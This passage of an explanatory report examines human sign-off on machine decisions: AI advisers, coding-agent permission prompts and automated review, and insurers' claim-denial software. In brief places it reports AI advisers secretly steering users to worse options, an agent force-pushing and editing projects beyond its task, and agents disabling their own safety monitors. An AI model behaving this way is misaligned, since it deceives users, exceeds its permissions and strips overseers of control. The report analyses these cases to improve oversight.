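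People may also remain satisfied with an adviser that has worked against them. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment by Sahand Sabour, June Liu and colleagues, in which 233 participants considered ordinary decisions such as which fitness tracker to buy or how to handle a fight with a friend. Some of the AI advisers secretly promoted a worse option, and shifted preferences towards it by up to 38 points in the financial decisions and 20 in the emotional ones. In the financial decisions, 86.8 per cent of participants called one of these advisers helpful, and 78.9 per cent said so of a version that also used established techniques of influence, compared with 97.5 per cent for the neutral adviser. A company that monitored only user satisfaction would see a dip, but would probably not suspect that the adviser was deliberately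 steering users towards worse options.

### Changing how the agent presents the options

Telling people about a conflict of interest is the easiest remedy, and the fund experiment tested it. In one version, investors knew that the chatbot came from a bank that profited if they chose the promoted fund. The chatbot influenced them as much as it did when it had a neutral label. Greubel and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Salvi and others with a similar result for sponsored products. Disclosure gives people a reason to be suspicious but doesn't help them work out which fund is better. Analysts at Greenfields who learned that their agent leaned toward one option would have been in a similar position, although their training might have made them better at finding the opposing case.

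Herdağdelen and colleagues propose instead that an agent should give the best argument for each option. This addresses the one-sidedness and would at least show the analyst that she has a choice to make. Analysts may not have noticed this in many of the 39 per cent of decisions where they neither took a position nor asked a question. The trial had no group with a balanced agent, so the size of the benefit is unknown. An analyst who hears two good arguments and still has no preference may just ask the agent which option it would choose, and so end up with the default. The agent also writes both arguments, and may write a better one for the option it prefers.

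They also suggest that the agent ask for the person's view before giving its own. The figures on switching partly test this idea. Analysts who had taken a side kept to it 40 per cent of the time when the agent disagreed, whereas only 14 per cent of all choices went against the agent's lean. Asking first might therefore help a good deal, but the analysts who volunteered a position probably held it more firmly than someone who gives one only because the agent asks. Even a weakly held first answer would be worth recording, because a company could compare it with the final choice and count how often people moved towards the agent, which it can't learn from their justifications.

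Cognitive forcing goes further by making people think before they can see or accept the machine's answer, for instance through a delay or a compulsory question. The Behavioural Insights Team's reflective chatbot, which took a similar approach, had no clear effect on sunk-cost bias, and many users gave up on it. Paid analysts would have more reason to persist, but they would also have deadlines, and if every small decision came with a compulsory question, they could soon start answering without much thought.

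Turner recommends using the instruction file that coding agents read before they start work. There, the analyst can ask the agent to make each judgement call explicit and explain why a competent analyst might decide differently. Turner would also want to know how the conclusions change under the alternatives, and an agent, unlike a human assistant, can run all of them. Four decisions with two options each make 16 analyses. If 14 of them put the gain above 4 per cent, the choice of method hardly matters and the analyst can reasonably follow the agent. If only 7 do, she can tell the board which decisions the answer depends on. She can check these results by rerunning the code, which she can't do with a persuasive paragraph. The method still covers only the alternatives that somebody has listed, and it gives her no way to tell which of the 16 analyses to believe.

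Organisations can also reserve some decisions for people. A signature on a recommendation is supposed to be evidence of independent judgement, and Herdağdelen and colleagues warn that this evidence is becoming less reliable. According to KIberblick, they advise teams to identify the decisions that need a person's own judgement and to set aside time for them. At Greenfields, the analyst and her agent could still choose the comparison method, provided she reports what the other method would have shown. The board should decide how to weight small and large farms, preferably before its members learn which answer each weighting would produce.

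## Coding agents that ask for permission before they act

Programmers who use coding agents must choose which decisions to keep for themselves dozens of times a day. A coding agent such as Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex reads and edits a project's files and runs commands on the programmer's computer, but it must ask permission before some of these actions. Both companies have published figures on what happens when their agents ask, and have since built ways for them to ask far less often.

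### From proposal to prompt

Suppose a programmer asks an agent to correct the dates on her company's invoices. The agent finds the faulty code and concludes that it needs a software library that her computer lacks. The approval gate then works in four steps:

1. The agent proposes a command that downloads and installs the library.
2. The harness, the ordinary software that connects the agent to the computer, compares the command with a list of rules. A rule may allow the command, block it or call for a prompt.
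3. If a prompt appears, the programmer allows the command once, allows it and others like it from now on, or refuses.
4. The harness runs the command or reports the refusal to the agent, which carries on from there.

In March 2026, Claude Code still required approval by default for every file edit and shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system), according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*.

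Answering "don't ask again" turns one decision into a rule. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code offers this answer only when the prompt can display everything the rule would allow, and permission to edit files expires when the session ends. Programmers can also write rules by hand, and many write very broad ones. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by June 49.5 per cent of active command-line users had written a rule allowing shell commands. Five per cent allowed any command, and another 43 per cent allowed anything run through an interpreter such as Python. The second kind of rule is hardly narrower, since a Python script can delete files or send them anywhere. In *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) found that a sizeable minority of users inside OpenAI also wrote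 very broad rules. One settings file always allowed the agent to start a second agent with no restrictions.

A programmer who reads the prompts may still not learn what a command will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and files, and traced 105 of them partly to the way users reviewed actions. In 80 of these, the user had approved everything automatically, and in 31, the prompt showed a command without its effects; some reports had both problems. For example, the command "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but it runs whatever the file contains.

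The agent often writes both the command and its explanation, so it can make a dangerous command sound safe. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) recommends that the harness put its own warning above the agent's explanation. This is a sensible precaution, given how readily the analysts at Greenfields adopted the arguments of the agent that was steering them.

### Actions, plans and interruptions

A programmer can approve each command, approve a written plan before the agent starts, or watch the agent work and stop it if necessary. Approving each command lets her block any that she recognises as harmful. Approving a plan lets her change the direction of the work while changes are still easy to make, but she doesn't see the commands that will carry it out. Watching lets her redirect the agent at any time, but everything goes ahead unless she intervenes, as under the veto rule on the scale of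 automation, and she can't react in time to stop a command that deletes a folder in half a second.

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97 per cent of permission prompts but reject 39 per cent of plans. Users often reject a plan to ask for a better one, so the rejection rate doesn't measure how many plans were dangerous. The difference does suggest that people have views about plans, which describe in ordinary language what the agent will build, but few views about individual commands.

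As people gain experience with coding agents, they move from approving each action towards watching the agent and interrupting when needed. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20 per cent of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40 per cent. Users with around 10 sessions interrupted 5 per cent of turns (the stretch of work between the user's instruction and the agent's next stop), while more experienced users interrupted about 9 per cent. Anthropic concludes that experienced users still oversee the agent, but do so by stepping in when something goes wrong instead of approving each step.

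That may be right, but there are more ordinary explanations. When an agent never pauses for approval, its user has to interrupt it to give any direction. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, as Anthropic acknowledges. And preventing harm does not appear among the leading reasons for interrupting. About 32 per cent of interruptions supplied missing technical context or a correction, 17 per cent came when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7 per cent came when the user had enough help to continue alone. Some of the corrections may still have prevented harm.

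The power to interrupt an agent is also of little use if nobody is watching it. Half of all turns lasted less than about 45 seconds, but by early January 2026 the longest 0.1 per cent ran for over 45 minutes. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. Among the survey respondents, who could choose both answers, 69.2 per cent said they interrupt, redirect or stop agents when necessary, and 40.2 per cent said they let agents run with little active monitoring. One interviewee said it was impossible to see what sub-agents, to which an agent hands parts of a task, were doing.

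### Two reviewers with the same approval rate

In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accept 93 per cent of permission prompts, a little below the 97 per cent the company reported in August. Anthropic takes the later figure as a sign that many users click through by reflex, which may well be true, but an approval rate cannot show whether they do.

Two reviewers might each see the same 1,000 prompts, 20 of which would cause harm. One ignores the content and approves 93 per cent at random. The other reads everything and refuses all 20 harmful commands, along with 50 harmless ones that she is unsure about, so she also approves 93 per cent.

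| | Random reviewer (on average) | Careful reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful commands refused, out of 20 | 1.4 | 20 |
| Harmless commands refused, out of 980 | 68.6 | 50 |
| Commands approved, out of 1,000 | 930 | 930 |
| Harmful commands that run | 18.6 | 0 |

Both reviewers approve 93 per cent of the commands. A reviewer who refused only the 20 harmful commands would approve 98 per cent. The higher approval rate in August could therefore mean that users had become less attentive, that the agent had begun proposing fewer harmful commands, or that users had stopped refusing harmless ones.

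Self-reports don't settle how carefully people review permission requests. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 47.7 per cent of those who answered the questions on permissions said they read requests carefully, 33.6 per cent that they skim them, and 20.6 per cent that they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, and the true share is probably higher. But 76.6 per cent said they look harder at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. If they do, they could approve hundreds of routine commands with little scrutiny and still catch most of the ones that matter.

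Skipping the reading can even be reasonable. If it takes 15 seconds to read a command properly, 1,000 commands take just over four hours. If 20 of them are harmful, the programmer spends about 12 minutes for each one she catches, which is worthwhile if each would have lost her a day's work. If only one is harmful, catching it takes four hours, and the boss in Aghion and Tirole's model would stop reading unless the damage was likely to be severe. The programmer seldom knows how many of the commands are harmful.

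### A dangerous command among the harmless ones

Measuring whether people check commands before approving them requires knowing which commands are harmful, so Anthropic supplied a harmful one itself. It hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, changed the text of one permission prompt to a clearly dangerous command that would never run. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what.

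Only 143 people, or 13.6 per cent, refused the command. Anthropic also gave the same commands to auto mode, a feature of Claude Code in which a second AI model reviews actions in place of the user. Auto mode blocked 937 of the commands, or 89 per cent, including 800 that people had approved. People refused only 6 that auto mode had allowed.

The testers caught about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. Someone who approved 97 per cent of prompts at random would catch 3 per cent, so reading the prompts was helping the testers very little by the end. This comparison is rough, because the testers may have approved ordinary prompts at a different rate from real users. The obvious explanation for the decline is approval fatigue, in which people pay less attention as they see more prompts. Another possibility is that people who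 click quickly get through more prompts, so the late group contained more careless testers from the start.

Real programmers probably do better than 13.6 per cent, because the testers had no stake in the code. Anthropic also sells the product that won the comparison. Still, ordinary users would have to be several times more attentive than the testers to match auto mode on these commands.

Fatigue cannot be the whole problem, because people also approve questionable actions in very short sessions. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked 113 people without a software background to supervise an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for the tasks that the user had set. The other seven went beyond them, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. Yan compared three designs:

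- People who approved every action themselves blocked 59.6 per cent of the seven.
- People in a second group received prompts only for the 10 actions that an AI reviewer had flagged, which included all seven. They blocked 53.9 per cent.
- People in a third group first set standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. They blocked about 40 per cent.

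The standing rules were supposed to settle most cases in advance, but people chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules and approved two-thirds of the excessive actions they were then asked about. In this group, 148 excessive actions went ahead, 133 of them because somebody clicked "allow". Participants in all three groups reported feeling in control.

People probably wanted some of the actions they approved. In the group that was asked to approve every action, 30 of 34 people let the assistant telephone the airport to confirm the flight, which nobody had requested but many travellers would welcome. Twelve of the 34 also let it permanently delete an old work timesheet, which is harder to excuse. Yan recruited extra people for the third group after random assignment had ended, so that group's poor result is less certain than the others. The second group's result matters most for what follows,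 because people approved almost half of the excessive actions even though the AI reviewer had flagged all of them.

Anthropic argued in its February study that a legal requirement to approve every action would create friction without necessarily making agents safer. The company has a commercial interest in that conclusion, but both experiments support it. Neither shows whether people would read a prompt that appeared once a week.

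### Sandboxes, risk tiers and automated review

A sandbox reduces the number of prompts by limiting the damage an agent can do. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* distinguishes the sandbox, which determines what Codex can do, from the approval policy, which determines when it must ask. With the usual settings, Codex can read and edit files and run commands inside the project folder, but it needs approval to change files elsewhere or go online. The programmer in the invoice example would see no prompts while the agent edited her templates, but one when it tried to download the library.

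Risk tiers sort actions by how much harm they could do. Anthropic says that in its auto mode, the agent may read and search files without review. It may also edit files inside the project, because version control, which stores earlier versions of the code, lets the programmer undo the edits. Most other actions, including shell commands and web requests, go to a reviewer. Tiers can save a lot of attention if serious actions are rare. In its February study, Anthropic estimated that only 0.8 per cent of the actions agents took through its public programming interface were irreversible, so an agent that asked permission only for those would ask about 8 times per 1,000 actions.

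Automated review replaces the person at the gate with a second AI model. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate its effect with 10,000 actions by Codex inside OpenAI:

| What happened | Actions |
|---|---|
| Ran inside the sandbox without review | 9,280 |
| Went to the AI reviewer, which approved them | 713 |
| Went to the AI reviewer, which refused them, after which Codex found a safer way | 4 |
| Went to the AI reviewer, which refused them, after which Codex stopped to ask the user | 3 |

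With the reviewer, only three of the 720 actions outside the sandbox interrupted somebody; without it, all of them would have. OpenAI reports that sessions overall stop for human approval about 200 times less often than under manual approval.

In Claude Code, the reviewer works in two stages. A fast filter first flags anything suspicious, including 8.5 per cent of harmless actions. The model then reasons about each flagged action at greater length, which cuts the share of harmless actions blocked to 0.4 per cent. The second stage also releases some dangerous actions that the first had caught. When Anthropic tested the system on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone further than its user wanted, the system missed 17 per cent, or about nine. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be between 9 and 30 per cent.

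Anthropic shows the automated reviewer the user's messages and the agent's commands but removes the agent's explanations, so they cannot lead it to a bad decision. Tests that included the explanations gave worse results. A human approver could also read the command before the reasons, but few permission prompts make that easy.

These systems are now replacing the permission prompt in ordinary use. Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans from 14 August 2026, and in October it announced the same default for most Claude apps on those plans. Claude Code returns to manual approval after three blocked actions in a row or twenty in a session. According to OpenAI's documentation, Codex still sends approval requests to the user unless somebody switches on automated review.

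Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Among those with manual approval, 6.3 per cent contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment, because people chose their own mode and may have used manual approval for riskier work. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems, and it wrote in March that auto mode could be a step backwards for someone who really checks every action.

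### How far a permission reaches

According to Anthropic, when the automated reviewer made a mistake, it had usually recognised that an action was dangerous but wrongly decided that the user had agreed to it. In one case the user had written "Clean up the PR" (a pull request, which is a set of changes waiting for colleagues to accept). The agent took this as a reason to force-push, which overwrites the shared history of the code. Cleaning up might include a force-push, but the user hadn't mentioned one.

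People run into the same problem with permissions they have given deliberately. One practitioner told Salerno and colleagues about giving an agent access to a whole workspace so that it could change one project. The agent also changed other projects, which its permissions allowed but its task did not include. According to The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026), OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 that two of its agents had disabled or weakened safety monitoring during coding jobs. The company said it had not determined whether the agents had followed their instructions too zealously or were tending to evade monitoring.

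It can also be unclear how much a refusal covers. Another interviewee refused several of an agent's requests while fixing a bug. The agent stopped asking and continued another way, and the interviewee could not tell whether this was consistent with the earlier refusals. Users normally want an agent to look for another way, and both Codex and Claude Code encourage this after a block. But with a single "no" button, someone who refuses to let an agent open a password file cannot specify whether the file is off limits or the agent should not do anything that requires the password.

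Salerno and colleagues recommend that tools let people distinguish between refusing an action and ruling out a whole approach, and that prompts show whether an action can be undone. They also warn against software that learns a person's preferences from her past approvals. If she clicked "allow" forty times because she was tired or had a deadline, such software would treat those clicks as her preference and approve the forty-first request for her.

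### What to build and how to build it

Losing most permission prompts would matter less if people had already handed over the decisions those prompts covered. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. A model identified the meaningful decisions in each session and classified each as made by the user or the agent. On average, people made about 70 per cent of the planning decisions, such as what to do, which approach to take and when the work is finished, and about 20 per cent of the execution decisions, such as which files to change and which commands to run.

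Plans cover the decisions that people still make themselves, while permission prompts mostly cover execution. This helps explain why users reject many more plans than commands. It also supports replacing the prompts, since a programmer who stops approving each command gives up few real decisions.

She can also contribute subject knowledge that the agent may lack. In the same study, people who showed a good grasp of the subject they were working on achieved verified success in 28 to 33 per cent of sessions, compared with 15 per cent for novices. People in software jobs did only slightly better than everyone else. An accountant who knows how invoices should work can direct an agent well without being able to judge its shell commands.

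These figures give naming a file the same weight as choosing a database. They also don't separate plans that users thought of themselves from plans that the agent proposed and users accepted, although that difference matters most for real authority.

The boundary between "what" and "how" can also be hard to find. Suppose the agent correcting the invoice dates also rewrites invoices the company has already sent. The agent treats this as one more step in the correction, but to the accountant, altering an issued invoice is a separate decision that could affect tax and customers. A sandbox would allow the change if the invoices were in the project folder. A system of risk tiers would treat it as an ordinary edit that version control can reverse. An automated reviewer might approve it because the user asked for correct dates.

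Each replacement leaves people a different decision, usually an earlier one. A sandbox requires someone to decide where the boundary lies, while risk tiers and automated review require someone to decide which actions count as dangerous and what counts as consent. These are meta decision rights, and a company that keeps the default settings leaves them to the developer, Anthropic or OpenAI. Claude Code comes with more than twenty blocking rules that users can edit, and companies can replace part of the policy that Codex's reviewer follows.

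The agent can still bring a choice to the programmer by stopping on its own. In the February study, Anthropic found that Claude Code did this more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. The most common reason was to offer a choice between approaches, which accounted for 35 per cent of stops, while only 11 per cent were to get approval or confirmation. When a coding agent offers such a choice, it acts as an intelligent choice architecture and writes the menu itself. The programmer will see a menu about the issued invoices only if the agent recognises that there is a choice to make. She could instead write a rule beforehand that puts them off limits, as about half of the practitioners in Salerno and colleagues' survey do with their own guardrails, but then she has to anticipate the problem.

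## Health insurers: doctors signing off denials proposed by software

American health insurers had human approval steps long before coding agents did. In many states, an insurer may refuse a claim on medical grounds only after one of its own doctors has reviewed it. If the doctor approves a wrong denial, someone else has to pay the bill, whereas a programmer who approves a coding agent's harmful command usually damages her own project.

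### A list, a batch and a signature

In 2023 ProPublica, a non-profit news organisation, and The Capitol Forum described PxDx ("procedure to diagnosis"), a system that the insurer Cigna had used for more than a decade. Cigna keeps a list of tests and treatments and, for each one, the diagnoses that justify paying for it. A claim then goes through four steps:

1. A doctor's office bills Cigna, giving one code for the test and another for the patient's diagnosis.
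2. The software looks for the pair on the list. If it finds the pair, Cigna pays, and none of its doctors sees the claim.
3. If the pair is missing, the software marks the claim for denial and adds it to a batch.
4. A medical director, a doctor whom Cigna employs to review claims, signs the batch electronically, and the patient receives a letter calling the test "not medically necessary".

Former employees told ProPublica that medical directors signed denials without seeing patients' records. One former Cigna doctor said it took about ten seconds to deny 50 claims. According to internal documents, Cigna's doctors denied over 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Three medical directors signed at least 264,000 denials in January and February of that year.

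At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 denials take 100 hours. At five minutes each, they would take 25,000 hours, or 12.5 years for one doctor working 2,000 hours a year. Cigna would have needed about 75 doctors working full-time on denials to finish in the same two months.

Batch signing also made it worthwhile to deny claims that Cigna used to pay. Former executives said that an ordinary denial, which passes through a nurse and then a medical director, can cost a few hundred dollars to process, so paying for a cheap test cost less than denying it. In 2014 Cigna considered adding a test for nerve damage to the list. It had been paying for every such test without review, and it estimated that listing the test would produce over 17,800 denials a year and save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per denial. If each denial had cost $200 to process, Cigna would have lost money, but with batch signing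 it could keep nearly all of the saving.

Even so, Cigna could have afforded to have a doctor look briefly at each file. If a doctor's time costs $150 an hour (an invented figure), spending five minutes on each of the 17,800 files would cost $222,500, less than a tenth of the $2.4 million.

Cigna added the test although an internal presentation had warned of "a negative customer experience". Whoever made that choice exercised a meta decision right and settled thousands of future claims. The medical directors who later signed the denials had formal authority over each claim but very little left to decide.

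### Cigna's reply

Cigna (2023) responded in July that the press had misrepresented a process for paying doctors faster. It described PxDx as simple sorting software that matches codes and uses no algorithms, artificial intelligence or machine learning. Cigna said it applies PxDx only after treatment, to about 50 low-cost tests and procedures such as chemical peels and vitamin D tests, so nobody goes without care because of it. According to Cigna, the software approves 94 per cent of the claims it checks, and its denials make up less than 1 per cent of all Cigna's claims. A doctor's office can resubmit a denied claim with a different diagnosis code, and doctors in Cigna's network should not bill the patient for a denied test.

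If Cigna's policy covers a test only for certain diagnoses, a reviewer may learn little from the patient's file, and a wrong code is easy to correct. Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive whose team built the system, told ProPublica that it let the company cheaply identify claims it had a right to deny.

The 94 per cent, however, describes the software, not the doctors. If Cigna denied the other 6 per cent, 300,000 denials imply about 5 million claims over the two months, so Cigna's figure and ProPublica's could both be right. Whether the software counts as AI makes little difference to who decides, because a fixed list can settle a claim before a doctor sees it as completely as a trained model can, though a list is easier to inspect.

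The main disagreement is about the fourth step. Cigna says its medical directors review the claims whose codes don't match. It told ProPublica it was "incorrect" to say the directors could reject claims without examining them, but would not give details. Muney said no doctor or nurse reviewed these claims.

One patient's experience suggests that reading a patient's records can change the decision but isn't enough by itself. Nick van Terheyden, a physician, had bone pain, and a $350 blood test confirmed a vitamin D deficiency. Cigna refused to pay for the test. On appeal, a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because van Terheyden's records showed no earlier deficiency, which he could hardly have documented without a test. An outside reviewer then read his records and found the test necessary, and Cigna eventually paid.

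The courts have not yet established how carefully the medical directors reviewed claims. Patients filed a class action against Cigna in California in July 2023. In its *Motion to Dismiss* (2024), Cigna argued that two of them had no case because PxDx had not denied their claims. Hilton reports in *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit* that the judge later rejected some of the plaintiffs' legal claims but let them amend their complaint. The parties were still exchanging evidence in August 2026, and Cigna had by then produced nearly 2.1 million pages, according to their *Joint Stipulation* (2026).

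### nH Predict and the length of a stay

nH Predict estimates how long a patient will need ongoing care, whereas PxDx checks bills after treatment. UnitedHealth, the largest American health insurer, uses nH Predict in Medicare Advantage, the privately run version of the public insurance scheme for older people. The patients have left hospital for a skilled nursing facility, which provides daily nursing or rehabilitation, and the tool compares them with records of past patients. naviHealth, which UnitedHealth bought in 2020, operates the tool and reviews whether the insurer should keep paying.

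The lead plaintiff in a class action in Minnesota is the estate of Gene Lokken, who broke his leg and ankle in 2022 at 91. Potter (2026), in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*, writes that UnitedHealth covered his rehabilitation for about 19 days, after which his family paid for nearly a year of care until he died. In the *Amended Rule 26(f) Report* (2025), a joint filing in which each side summarises its case, the plaintiffs allege that the software nH Predict was the main factor in how much care a patient received. They say nurses and doctors had to follow its estimate precisely, with no freedom to judge the individual patient.

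Potter, a former Cigna executive who now criticises the industry, also describes internal naviHealth documents with a 2023 target of keeping stays within 1 per cent of the projected days. If the target applied to a group of 100 patients with projected stays of 20 days each, their total could exceed the projected 2,000 days by only 20, which is less than three extra weeks for one patient.

UnitedHealth denies that the tool decides anything. According to UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), about 2,000 care coordinators (nurses, therapists and other licensed professionals) may approve care but not deny it. A coordinator who can't establish that care is necessary refers the case to one of about 122 medical directors, who examine the patient's clinical information and apply Medicare's criteria without relying on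 nH Predict. The coordinators use the tool to plan ahead, for example by arranging help at home before the patient leaves.

If this account is accurate, the gate has the opposite default from PxDx. A coordinator needs a doctor's agreement to stop payment but not to approve another week, so the easier course favours the patient. A target for length of stay could cancel that advantage by making each extra day count against the coordinator.

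UnitedHealth also acknowledges that coordinators use nH Predict to help decide when to review whether a patient still needs care, though it says they make the final choice of date. The dates alone can affect whether a patient keeps coverage. Suppose that each review has a one-in-ten chance of ending coverage. A patient reviewed on days 14, 21 and 28 has a 27 per cent chance of losing coverage by day 28 (1 − 0.9³ = 0.271), compared with 10 per cent for a patient first reviewed on day 28. The software could therefore shorten stays even if no doctor consulted it about a denial.

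### What the court has and has not decided

In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim dismissed five of the seven claims because the federal Medicare Act overrides them. The remaining two concern UnitedHealth's contract with its members, which promised that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions. UnitedHealth replies that physicians made every denial. To win, the plaintiffs will probably have to show that the physicians' part was a formality and that they had no real authority over the denials.

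In its *Order* of March 2026, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota did not decide whether nH Predict makes coverage decisions, but it gave the plaintiffs access to much of the relevant evidence. This includes documents on how naviHealth evaluates and pays coordinators and medical directors, what savings UnitedHealth expected, and whether anyone designed the tool to replace doctors' decisions. The plaintiffs will not get the source code or the underlying data, so they may learn what managers told staff to do with an estimate but not exactly how the software produced it.

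The order also cites a Senate investigation, *Refusal of Recovery* (Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, 2024), which found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay rose from 8.7 per cent in 2019 to 22.7 per cent in 2022. naviHealth started working for UnitedHealth in July 2019, so the timing fits the plaintiffs' account. But naviHealth brought its own staff and procedures as well as its software, and any of them could have raised the rate. The figures also cover prior authorisation, in which the insurer decides before treatment starts, whereas the dispute over nH Predict is mostly about ending stays that have already begun.

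UnitedHealth Group's *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), filed in September, again denies the central allegations and opposes treating the plaintiffs as a class. The court had not certified a class by then. Elkins (2026), in *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, gave the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to seek certification and said the case should be ready for trial by December 2027. On 1 September, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota (2026) gave the plaintiffs' experts more time and asked both sides to propose new dates for later steps, so the trial may be delayed further.

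### Why a reviewer signs

A medical director who agrees with a denial proposed by PxDx only has to sign it. To reach a different answer, she must read the record, form a view and perhaps justify an exception.

One Cigna medical director denied about 60,000 claims in a month. A doctor who works 167 hours a month and spends five minutes on each file can finish about 2,000. Even a conscientious director could not have read 60,000 files, and whoever set the size of the queue determined how much reading was possible.

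Cigna also sent its medical directors a monthly scorecard of how fast they had cleared PxDx cases. Every claim in the queue arrives marked for denial, so judging doctors on speed gives them a reason to deny, whether or not anyone intended it. Cigna says its medical directors have no incentive to deny claims, which may be true of their pay.

The company has a financial reason to leave this arrangement alone. Suppose the software flags 100 claims of $300 each, 10 of them wrongly. At $150 an hour, reading them all costs $1,250 and recovers $3,000 for patients and their doctors, so it is worth doing overall. But whoever pays the claims spends an extra $4,250, less any savings on appeals. In Aghion and Tirole's model, a boss checks proposals because bad ones cost her money, whereas a wrong denial saves the payer money, so the payer gains from more careful checking only if patients appeal, regulators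 intervene or customers leave.

Cigna replies that the savings go to its clients, such as employers that fund their own staff's health plans, and that it "does not profit by denying claims". But Muney was certain that PxDx had improved the company's profits. Even if all the savings go to employers, Cigna benefits when they choose an insurer that keeps their costs down. Employees also gain from lower premiums, and some of the denied tests are unnecessary, so an insurer that paid every claim would also be a poor one.

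### What appeals can reveal

Appeals are rare, so they correct few wrong denials and do little to make careless review expensive for insurers. Cigna expected only 5 per cent of people to appeal a PxDx denial, so it would have kept about 95 per cent of the savings even if it had lost every appeal.

Patients have several reasons not to appeal. Some are ill, some would rather pay a bill of a few hundred dollars than dispute it, and some may agree with the decision. UnitedHealth Group explains in a footnote that when Medicare Advantage coverage in a skilled nursing facility is about to end, the patient receives a notice but gets a detailed explanation only after appealing. Patients therefore have to decide whether to appeal before they have seen the full case for ending coverage.

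The best-known figure in the nH Predict dispute, a "90 per cent error rate", comes from appeals. As Potter explains, the plaintiffs allege that patients won about 90 per cent of their appeals but that only about 0.2 per cent of patients appealed. For every 10,000 denials, that would mean 20 appeals and 18 reversals. The error rate among the other 9,980 could be far lower if patients appealed mainly when they had a strong case, but it could also be high if those with the strongest cases were too unwell to appeal.

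Figures for all Medicare Advantage insurers leave the range of possible error rates almost as wide. Potter reports that they refused 3.2 million requests for prior authorisation in 2023, that patients or their doctors appealed about 12 per cent of the refusals, and that more than 80 per cent of those appeals succeeded. At least 307,000 refusals, or just under 10 per cent, were therefore reversed. The share of refusals that were wrong could be anywhere from about 10 per cent, if every refusal that nobody appealed was correct, to about 98 per cent, if all of those were wrong.

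A reversal does not prove that the first reviewer made a mistake, because appeals often bring new documents. A denial that was reasonable on an incomplete file may look wrong once the file is complete. A high reversal rate is a good reason to check denials that were never appealed, but it does not show how many of them were wrong.

According to ProPublica, Cathy McMorris Rodgers, a congressional committee chair, wrote to Cigna in 2023 that if its reversal rates resembled those in Medicare Advantage, PxDx was leading patients to pay for care that their insurance should cover. It is doubtful that the rates are similar, because PxDx checks low-cost tests after they are done, while the Medicare figures concern requests made before treatment. Cigna's own figures would be needed to settle the question.

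A random sample of denials would be more informative than any number of appeals. Independent doctors could review 400 denials, including uncontested ones, with the full records and without knowing the original decision. This would estimate the share of wrong denials to within about 5 percentage points and take 200 hours at half an hour each. It would also directly test the doctors who signed the denials, instead of inferring their care from how often they sign. Anthropic ran a similar test when it inserted a dangerous command among ordinary permission prompts.

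### Rules about signatures, records and time

American lawmakers have mostly responded by specifying who must make the decision. Some of the newer rules also cover what that person must consider.

California's Senate Bill 1120, in force since January 2025, is the model for many of them. It bars AI, algorithms and any "other software tool" from denying, delaying or modifying care on grounds of medical necessity. A doctor or other competent licensed professional must make that decision after considering the treating doctor's recommendation, the patient's history and the individual circumstances. The law applies to reviews both before and after treatment, and its wording covers software as simple as code matching, so an insurer could not escape it by arguing that a system like PxDx is not AI.

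Texas went further on paper with Senate Bill 815, which has barred automated systems from making an adverse decision "wholly or partly" since September 2025. Arizona's House Bill 2175, in effect since July 2026, requires a medical director to review each medical denial individually, exercise independent judgement and not rely solely on anyone else's recommendation. Signing 50 denials in ten seconds would be hard to reconcile with the Arizona law, although it does not define how much reading counts as a review.

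State laws have limited reach. Federal law largely exempts self-funded employer health plans from state insurance rules, and these plans cover most Americans who have insurance through work. The Medicare Act also overrides most state regulation of Medicare Advantage, as the dismissed claims in Minnesota illustrate.

In April 2023, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that runs Medicare, issued its own rule for Medicare Advantage coverage from 2024. Insurers must base decisions on the individual patient's circumstances, including medical history, doctors' recommendations and clinical notes. A doctor or other professional with relevant expertise must review a medical denial before the insurer issues it. In February 2024, CMS added that an insurer may use software to predict the length of a stay, but may not end coverage based on that prediction alone. This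 addresses how the plaintiffs allege nH Predict was used, but not whether an insurer may use a prediction to choose the date of a review.

CMS is also testing prior authorisation in traditional Medicare, which has seldom required it. A six-year pilot called WISeR began in six states in January 2026 and covers selected services, such as skin substitutes and knee arthroscopy for osteoarthritis. Private companies use AI and other software to screen requests, but only a licensed clinician may refuse one. The companies receive a share of the spending they prevent, so, like insurers, they gain when the clinicians they employ refuse requests. CMS tries to offset this incentive by adjusting the payments for quality, auditing the companies and letting doctors resubmit a refused request as often as they like.

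| Rule | Who must make a denial | What that person must consider | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
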